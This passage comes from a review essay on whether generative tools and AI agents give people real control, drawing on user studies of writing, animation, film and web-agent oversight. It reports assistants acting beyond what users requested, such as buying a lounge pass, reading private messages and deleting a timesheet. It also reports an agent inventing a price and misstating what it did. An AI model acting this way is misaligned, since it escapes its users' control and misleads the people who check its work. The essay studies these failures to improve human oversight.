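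Incipit's scene generator doesn't register edits to the story's premises, and the prose can depart from the plan in other ways too. Liu and Zhao report that the software checks whether each chapter refers to an existing story beat when it creates or edits the chapter outline. But if the writer later changes the beats, the software doesn't recheck all the chapters, and it drops the links between chapters and beats once the writer confirms the plan. An automatic review of the finished prose reads at most the first 6,000 characters, about 1,000 words, so it would miss most contradictions in a long story.

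Liu and Zhao propose a more informative study than any of these. Writers would work with a chat interface, with Incipit's outline alone, and with the full system, which adds a library of ideas about literature and human experience. Judges who didn't know which system had produced the work would rate the outlines and the prose separately. This would help show whether a good plan leads to a good story, though the outline condition would also include a planning dialogue that the chat interface lacks. The study would also need a version in which the generator ignored the writer's edits, to separate actual control from the feeling of control.

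### Repairing prose and repairing footage

Writers can correct a generated story by editing its text. If the dog trots straight to the woman when it should hesitate, the writer can delete that sentence and write the hesitation herself. Someone with the same problem in a video clip would usually have to change an input and generate the clip again, because very few people can repaint six seconds of footage. Video users therefore depend more on a storyboard for control than writers do on an outline. The 2019 experiment fits this view, since people who could edit the text did well without access to the plan.

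Finding a fault takes longer in prose than in a 30-second film. A 3,500-word story takes about 15 minutes to read, and an 80,000-word novel takes more than five hours. An outline can save more time on longer works by revealing a problem before the model writes the chapters.

It is also easier to keep the parts a writer likes in text than in video. A language model writes in order, so she can change the plan for chapter nine and leave the first eight chapters unchanged, though she may still have to add a hint to chapter two if the new chapter nine reveals that the dog belongs to a neighbour. A video model that denoises all its shots together can't guarantee that earlier shots will stay the same when a later one changes.

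Fixing a scene by hand can also make the prose contradict the outline. If the outline sends the dog home with the woman but the writer changes the scene so that it runs away, the next generated scene may still put it on her sofa. NarrativeLoom reduces this risk by giving the model up to 8,000 tokens of the earlier story as it writes, enough to hold all of a typical story from the study. Most of a novel wouldn't fit, so the writer would need to change the outline as well.

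## Do video and animation makers gain control, or only feel that they have it?

Several research teams have built video and animation tools around intermediate steps and asked animators and filmmakers to try them. Most participants reported feeling in control, but the teams rarely checked whether the finished work came closer to what the participants wanted.

### An animation tool with two checkpoints

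The OmniScribble tool animates line drawings. The user picks a drawing, such as a bird on a branch, and a caption that describes how it should move. Before the tool can render the animation, the pen strokes must be grouped by object and each object needs a path to follow. Users can group the strokes and draw the paths by hand. In the AI mode, a model proposes the groups of strokes and waits for approval, then proposes the paths and waits again. At each checkpoint the user can accept the proposal, edit it, or ask for another and explain what was wrong.

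The same software renders the animation in both modes. It moves, turns and resizes each object along its approved path, and a separate process adds bending and flexing. Editing a path should therefore change the movement directly, which a keyframe often does not do.

*OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) compared the two modes. Eight people aged 20 to 25, most of them university students, each made two animations by hand and two with AI proposals. Half started by hand and half with the AI. Timing stopped when the participant pressed "Render", so the times exclude rendering.

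| Median result | By hand | With AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 233 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Match with the intended motion (1 to 7) | 6 | 7 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6 | 7 |

All eight participants were faster with the AI. If neither mode were faster, all eight would be faster in the same mode less than 1% of the time. The difference in felt control is much less certain. Four people rated their control higher with the AI, one rated it lower and three rated it the same. Among the five whose ratings differed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

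The ratings for intended motion also need careful interpretation, because participants were judging how well the animation followed captions the researchers had assigned, not instructions of their own.

### Why people repaired some errors and regenerated others

Participants immediately accepted 27 of the AI's 32 proposals: 15 of the 16 groupings and 12 of the 16 sets of paths. Five participants stepped in once each, and three never did.

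In interviews, participants said they fixed small, local errors themselves, such as a stroke in the wrong group or a slight error in a path. Dragging one point is quick and leaves the rest unchanged, while a new proposal might lose parts that were already right. They preferred to ask the AI to try again when the whole movement was wrong, such as when an object travelled backwards or at the wrong speed. These errors are easy to describe, but redrawing the movement is slow. With a sketch of the stray dog, a user might drag one point to make it stop nearer the woman, but ask for a new path if it ran away from her. Two participants asked for new paths and then adjusted them by hand.

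Time also influenced these decisions. The path stage took a median of 37 seconds when participants accepted the first proposal and 93 seconds when they corrected it. Some participants let small flaws pass because they didn't think a correction was worth the wait, or because they expected the rendering to smooth them out. Others accepted a path they hadn't imagined because they liked it. Trinh and colleagues suggest letting users lock the parts they approve and regenerate only the rest, which would make it less risky to ask for another proposal.

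### What the comparison leaves out

Participants could see and edit the groupings and paths in both modes. The modes differed only in who made the first draft, so the experiment tested the AI's help and not the visibility of the steps. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no end-to-end version for comparison. In such a version, the AI would render the animation without first showing its groupings and paths, and the user could only change the caption and try again. If people got equally good animations that way in the same time, the checkpoints would have added little beyond the feeling of having approved the steps.

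The researchers also planted no errors in the proposals, so the 27 quick acceptances could mean that participants judged good proposals correctly or that they missed some faults. The record of clicks would be the same if 5 of the 32 proposals were faulty and people caught all of them, or if 11 were faulty and people caught 45%. The second rate would be slightly too low to make a pause worthwhile in the earlier invented example of the film tool. Trinh and colleagues argue that participants stepped in selectively, since five of the eight did so at least once. This suggests that those five were paying attention when they stepped in, but only an experiment with known errors could measure how many faults people miss.

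### Filmmakers with rough 3D scenes

Professional filmmakers may have firmer ideas about what they want. In *PrevizWhiz*, Hu, Brudy and colleagues (2026) studied ten people who work in film, including two specialists in 3D and animation. The participants used a tool for previsualization, which means making a rough version of a scene before shooting it.

In PrevizWhiz, the user arranges simple 3D figures and cameras and sets their movements on a timeline. A four-level control, from strict to loose, sets how closely the restyled pictures follow the 3D scene. For a gesture or facial expression, the user can import another video, and the software extracts the performer's pose and depth from it. A video model then turns all of this into a polished clip.

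Each participant made clips for two short scripts, one about a man walking into his bedroom and one about two people talking in a street. Their median rating was 4 for creative control and 3 for whether the result matched what they had imagined. The difference is consistent with people feeling more control than they had, but a filmmaker could also direct the camera and lighting successfully and still be disappointed by a character's face.

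One participant described AI video in general as "not very controllable" and said, "We don't dare promise clients". Hu and colleagues used small video models with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the model in the oracle control ladder. Each clip took about a minute to generate, which limited how many versions people could try. A newer model might therefore narrow the gap between the two ratings. The study also didn't compare its tool with any other.

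Some participants did not want an exact match. Seven of the ten preferred the second-strictest setting for pictures, partly because it left room for surprises. Another preferred the loosest setting for its "more unexpected results". People who enjoy surprises can be very satisfied with a tool that gives them little control.

### A student film and its audience

Savytski, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality*, asked an audience to rate a finished film that students had made with CHIEF, a keyframe system that divides a script into eight-second clips. Each keyframe ends one clip and starts the next. AI agents then criticise the keyframes or clips from the point of view of ordinary viewers and film critics. The developers based these agents on YouTube comments and published reviews.

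CHIEF can respond to the criticism automatically, using a planning agent to decide what to change. In two one-minute test videos, this corrected local faults such as a bag floating in mid-air, but the developers found that it could also add new ones. In the creator-led mode, a person decides which criticisms to act on, describes the changes in plain language, and approves each regeneration.

A team of high-school students with no filmmaking experience used the creator-led mode to make a ten-minute film about an AI assistant that takes control of humanity. After one of the AI critics flagged a scene's imagery as generic science fiction, the students changed the scene from a calm blue laboratory to a tense break-in under red light. At a school screening, 20 viewers gave the film an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for an unrefined version.

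That is a large difference, but the unrefined version lacked the AI criticism and repeated attempts as well as the students' decisions. Repeated attempts alone can achieve a lot, as Vafa and colleagues found with images. To isolate the students' contribution, the researchers would have needed a version of the same film that CHIEF refined automatically for as many rounds. The audience's ratings also measure how much people liked the film, not how well it matched what the students had in mind. The red-lit break-in may have been closer to their original idea, or the students may have adopted a simulated critic's taste.

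### Seeing what a model will have to invent

A filmmaker can now record a scene and use a video model to show the same performance from a different camera path. If the camera filmed a woman from the side and the new path swings round to the front, the model has to invent much of her face. *Hybrid Cinematography* (Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a preview that marks the areas the model would have to invent before it generates anything.

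The software builds a cloud of 3D points from the recording and compares it with what the new camera path requires. Red hatching marks surfaces that the camera never filmed from a suitable direction. A colour scale marks places where the recording has too little detail or doesn't show the performer from the right side at the right moment. A slider blends the recorded path with the new one, and the preview updates within milliseconds. The filmmaker can choose a path between the two, film the missing background, or use the model to generate it.

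Seven filmmakers with 4 to 15 years of experience tried the preview on existing footage, then planned and filmed scenes with a phone. Before and after the session, they rated how comfortable they would be using a model to add a new camera move to their own recordings. The median rating rose from 4 to 6, and every participant's rating went up.

The filmmakers' actions suggest that their comfort reflected some real control. One edited the camera path 25 times to show less of the wall that the model had invented. Another needed 20 adjustments to reduce the invented material while keeping the effect he wanted. He finished the study more comfortable with the technology but also "more cautious about AI generated shots", which would probably not have happened if the tool had only made him feel in control. None of the seven filmmakers was willing to let the model invent the performer.

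The preview gives filmmakers control over what the model receives, but it doesn't show how convincing the parts the model invents will look. Tran and colleagues had no comparison group, and people who have just spent up to an hour trying a new tool with its researchers may rate it generously.

### Correcting an AI's assumptions

Wang and Pushkarna tested a tool that lets people correct an AI's assumptions. It draws a graph of the requested scene, with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things the AI added. It also asks three questions at a time, each with several possible answers and a "You Decide" button.

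The tool then writes the edits and answers into a longer prompt. The image generator receives this prompt and not the graph, so the "beliefs" the user corrects are a language model's reading of the request. The generator may interpret the prompt differently. One participant wanted the tool to give the generator the graph itself, so he could be more confident that the image would preserve complex relationships in the scene.

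Six of the eight participants said they had more control than with their usual AI tools, and nobody said they had less. But they made this comparison from memory, and the researchers had told them before the questionnaire that the study was about their sense of agency, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

Feeling in control also didn't necessarily make people feel like authors. On the scale where 3 meant no change, agency averaged 4.09 and authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit, averaged 2.75. Five of the six people who rated both control and authorship rated authorship about a point lower.

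### Feeling in control of a lottery

Psychologists have long studied whether people can feel in control of something they can't influence. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as being more confident of personal success than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, people who chose their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who received one at random.

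Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another experiment, which resembles a series of checkpoints. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, they could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Similarly, a user who has approved six keyframes one by one might keep a mediocre film when a fresh attempt would probably be better.

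Later research casts doubt on the effect of choice. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites four experiments from 1995 in which Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce earlier results, including Langer's. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. In one lottery, people who chose their numbers rated their chance of winning 5.49 out of 9, and people who received random numbers rated it 5.45.

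Klusowski and colleagues offer other explanations for Langer's results. People may like the ticket they picked, or fear the regret of giving it away and seeing it win. Beliefs people already hold can also create a misleading difference in confidence between those who choose a ticket and those who are assigned one. Suppose 60 people in a group of 300 think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 60 take that ticket and feel confident. If a computer assigns the tickets at random, only about 20 of the 60 get it. The group that chooses is more confident on average, even though choosing changes nobody's beliefs.

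These experiments mainly tested choice, so they provide less evidence about the effect of learning the numbers gradually. They do suggest that designers shouldn't expect a choice between meaningless options to make people feel powerful.

### Sliders that do nothing

To test whether people notice when a control on a screen doesn't work, Vaccaro and colleagues gave them a slider for adjusting the popularity of posts in a Twitter feed (*The Illusion of Control*, 2018). Some of the sliders put the posts in random order instead. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't meet their expectations, they often took responsibility for it. A user who repaints a coat in a storyboard and sees no change in the film might likewise assume that she did it badly.

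In 2018, a slider that didn't work raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025) tested the effect again with a US sample of 762 people and found a much smaller one. Providing a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that the benefit was below 0.45. A smaller follow-up with regular Twitter users also found only a small effect.

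Part of the reason is that fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it. Among those who used the fake slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. Merely having a slider on the screen had little effect, as did clicking a button that swapped the first two threads. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably came from people expecting the slider to work.

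The working and fake sliders produced similar feelings of control, so a high rating for felt control is weak evidence that a tool's controls work. But these results don't show that filmmakers are wrong about how much control they have. The larger study found only a small placebo effect, and users can check whether a coat is green more easily than whether a popularity filter works. People are more likely to misjudge their influence over qualities such as mood or pace, which they can read into many different clips.

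Researchers could test film tools in the same way, by comparing a storyboard the generator follows with one it ignores. Participants would first describe the film they wanted, so judges could compare the result with the description. Participants' ratings would show whether they noticed the difference.

### Is the feeling worth having anyway?

Creative people may care about more than whether the result matches their idea. For a hobbyist, making the film may be the main pleasure. Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure feelings, and they regard agency as central to well-being. One cinematographer in Tran and colleagues' study had seen generative tools as "unfaithful to my profession", but said of the new workflow, "now it feels like a helper". OmniScribble users associated ownership with guiding the important choices, and didn't need to do all the mechanical work themselves to feel it.

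This is a good reason to measure how people feel, and to keep them involved even when an AI could do the work alone. But it doesn't justify checkpoints that have no effect, and choices that change nothing may not give people that pleasure anyway. Klusowski and colleagues offered people four identical-looking chocolates without telling them that all four were the same flavour. After eating one, people who had chosen it rated their satisfaction 7.11 out of 9, and people who had been given one at random rated theirs 7.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

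Hsu and colleagues mention fake crosswalk buttons, which some designers defend because they do little harm and give people a sense of control. A storyboard that had no effect would be harder to defend, since a user might spend an hour on it. Professionals also have to satisfy other people, so a director who has promised a client a particular shot needs that shot, even if she enjoyed the process.

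A sense of ownership may depend more on where the idea came from than on how many decisions the tool offers. One designer in Wang and Pushkarna's study felt she definitely hadn't made the result. She thought she might have felt more ownership if she had used the tool to realise her own idea instead of exploring.

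## Do people catch the errors that visible steps reveal?

OmniScribble's users accepted most of the tool's proposals at once, which doesn't show how many faults they missed. Measuring how often people catch errors requires tasks with known right answers, which creative work rarely has. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of AI assistants that run errands and look things up on the web. These assistants also show intermediate steps, usually a written plan or a record of what they did, and researchers can mark their results right or wrong.

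### Editing a plan and approving its steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. For each errand, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into an action. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the result.

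Three of the six plans were faulty. In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Errand | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
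|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (faulty plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Alarm (good plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Average of all six | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing the plan fixed some runs of the currency errand, but approving actions fixed none. A participant who noticed the missing transaction couldn't add a step after the assistant had started working. A storyboard with a missing shot has a similar problem, because the user has no picture to reject.

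Approving each action did help with the trip. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who checked each action could correct it. Even so, more than three quarters of them ended up with a wrong result.

Editing somewhat worsened plans that were already good. On a five-point scale, the quality of the alarm plan fell from 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. Across all six errands, average quality fell from 3.8 to about 3.65.

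Taking part didn't help people judge which plans to trust either. In every group, about half of these judgements were right. Half the plans were faulty, so someone who trusted every plan would have done equally well, and many participants came close to trusting them all. In the two groups that couldn't edit, 79 to 97% of people trusted each faulty plan, and 81 to 97% trusted each good one. One participant who could edit wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

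The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, and a current one would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date. The trust judgements may be less dated, because a newer model's faulty plans would probably look at least as convincing. Even with a perfect plan, 235 of 717 runs went wrong.

### Approving one action after another

People may also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or refuse every action, and they allowed 40% of the ones that went beyond the user's requests.

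Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant later asked about the actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67% of them. Participants in both groups reported a high sense of control, as did those in a third group, where a model approved some actions for them.

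Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain as something people wanted. People may also have been less careful because the assistant had no access to their real money or files.

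### Small errors in a long record

Reviewing finished work is difficult too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an assistant that carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with such assistants.

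In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the assistant couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several concentrated on the final answer. Reading the record didn't always help, because it could be wrong. One participant read that the assistant had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the assistant had added only two. For the second study, the researchers therefore tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks:

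- A flowchart showed the assistant's actions in order.
- A short text explained the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- A checklist showed which of the task's requirements the assistant had met, and listed the assumptions it had made.

Participants caught the wrong answer in 9 of 23 judgements (39%) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52%) with the text and 15 of 23 (65%) with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers with the checklist (about nine minutes, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the text), and the extra time may have helped.

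### Why a sensible process is convincing

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that people take a sensible process as evidence of a correct answer, and that an overview encourages this by hiding errors in individual steps. For example, looking up prices on the aquarium's website is a good way to calculate the savings, but the answer will still be wrong if the assistant makes up one of the prices.

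A sensible-looking process can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an assistant gets 70% of its answers right, and its process looks sensible for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 63% of all its answers are right and have a sensible-looking process, while 24% are wrong and have one. A person who sees such a process should raise her confidence in the answer from 70% to 63/87, or about 72%.

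Participants also used the visible process to find errors, so hiding it wouldn't solve the problem. One noticed that the assistant had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. Some people found the checklist confusing because it was detached from the process, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other summaries.

Researchers had found similar problems with simpler models. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

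Written explanations can mislead people too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with relevant passages from the source document. Both helped people check answers more efficiently without lowering their overall accuracy. But the explanations made people rely more on the AI and miss more of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. One likely reason is that only the explanations recommended an answer.

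Effort also affects how much people rely on AI output. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding designs, even though they did worse with them. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier. When checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth, people tended to accept the AI's output.

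### Better displays, faster checks and more confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement opened the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and others with the usual one. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the usual one, but the difference could be due to chance.

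Overall accuracy rose only from 73% with the usual display to 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the usual display and 4.8 with the new one.

The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the assistant's own record, so if the assistant wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

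*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, meant to make checking more active. The tool reopens the web pages that an assistant relied on, with the same searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the assistant searches in Highland Park. HANSEL lets the user see the wrong location on the page and change it there.

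This saves people from reading much irrelevant material. In 96 recorded tasks, only a quarter of the assistants' steps contributed to the answer or helped to verify it. But HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages, and the model left out about one in seven of those that mattered.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary display for another four. They had to submit a correct answer, which is harder than spotting an error. When they succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display. The table compares accuracy and confidence in the two studies.

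| Display | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught or corrected | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI, usual | 73% | 13 of 24 | 4.2 |
| Magentic-UI, redesigned | 77% | 13 of 24 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary display in the HANSEL study | 75% | 17 of 28 | 4.8 |
| HANSEL | 82% | 19 of 28 | 6.1 |

HANSEL's improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the increase in confidence was clear. Some participants mainly checked that the assistant had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer, much as people did with Magentic-UI. Both studies were too small to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. The studies provide better evidence that these displays save time than that they help people catch more errors.

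Another approach is to involve people during the work. Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, a spreadsheet assistant that pauses after each important change so the user can question or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison. A film tool could do the same when the user edits a keyframe.

Sixteen people tried PISTA and a version of it that did all the work before showing the result. They felt more in control with PISTA and could explain its work in more detail. An average of 2.12 problems were found per PISTA session, compared with 1.75 for the other version, but that count includes problems the software pointed out. Participants completed about half of the required subtasks with either version. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

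### What changes when the step is a picture

A user can look over six keyframes much faster than she can read a record of a web search. She also judges the pictures directly, whereas Magentic-UI's record mixed screenshots with the assistant's descriptions of what it had done. In this respect, keyframes are more like the source passages in *To Believe or Not To Believe* than like the explanations.

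The user also knows best what she wanted. If she imagined a red coat, she can see that a green one is wrong without looking anything up. But she can change her mind. Even in the Magentic-UI studies, one participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a website, got five of the six and decided that was good enough. Such a decision is legitimate in creative work, so researchers can't count every departure from the original request as an error.

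For tasks that depend on taste, the HANSEL paper suggests showing the alternatives the assistant considered, so that people can compare its choices with their own preferences. A film tool could show two or three ways for the dog to approach the woman. This would help users choose, but also give them more pictures to check.

She may know what she wants and still miss a fault, such as the dog losing its collar between two keyframes or a stranger appearing in the background. Like the made-up child's price, these faults can be hard to notice because everything around them looks right. Six attractive pictures that tell the story in the right order may also reassure her the way a reasonable plan does, though the experiments on web assistants didn't test this.

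Other faults appear only after she has approved the keyframes. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gave five video models the opening frames of real clips along with captions. The researchers picked out generated clips with obvious physical faults, such as objects passing through each other, and mixed them with an equal number of real clips. Sixteen untrained viewers judged whether each clip looked physically realistic.

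The score is the percentage of real clips that viewers accepted minus the percentage of faulty clips they accepted. For example, viewers who accepted 90% of the real clips and 60% of the faulty ones would score 30. A perfect score is 100, and viewers who couldn't tell the clips apart would score 0. Depending on the video model, viewers scored 25 to 37 on ordinary scenes and 48 to 62 on scenes filmed from a person's own viewpoint. They therefore noticed many of the faults but missed many others, even though the researchers had chosen clips with clear faults.

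The opening frames were real, so inspecting those frames could not have prevented these faults. The best AI judges scored only 19 on ordinary scenes and 10 on first-person ones, so automatic checking could not replace watching the clips. The study used video models and judges from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

What viewers notice also depends on their goal. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people. In one generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while a second stick appears from nowhere. During normal viewing, people looked mostly at the balloon, while those trying to detect AI videos looked more at the extra stick. In another clip, a tennis ball changes colour while an orange ball rolls quickly past. Viewers who mistook this clip for a real one had looked more at other parts of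 the picture.

These are only two clips, but they suggest that someone checking the film about the dog should probably watch it twice. She will naturally watch whether the dog hesitates, so she needs a second viewing to look for faults, especially in the background and in details such as the collar.

The detection rates for web tasks don't carry over directly to films. A dog's missing collar may be easier to spot than a made-up price, or harder if the user is looking at the dog's face. It seems likely that with films, too, people can feel more confident without catching more errors, and that approving a plan doesn't protect them from faults that appear later. The detection rate for films also affects whether a tool should stop and ask at all.

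Researchers could measure how often users catch storyboard errors by removing the collar from one keyframe, adding a stranger to another, and counting how many users object before rendering. They would also need to include some storyboards without errors, because a user who rejects every storyboard would otherwise appear to catch every error.
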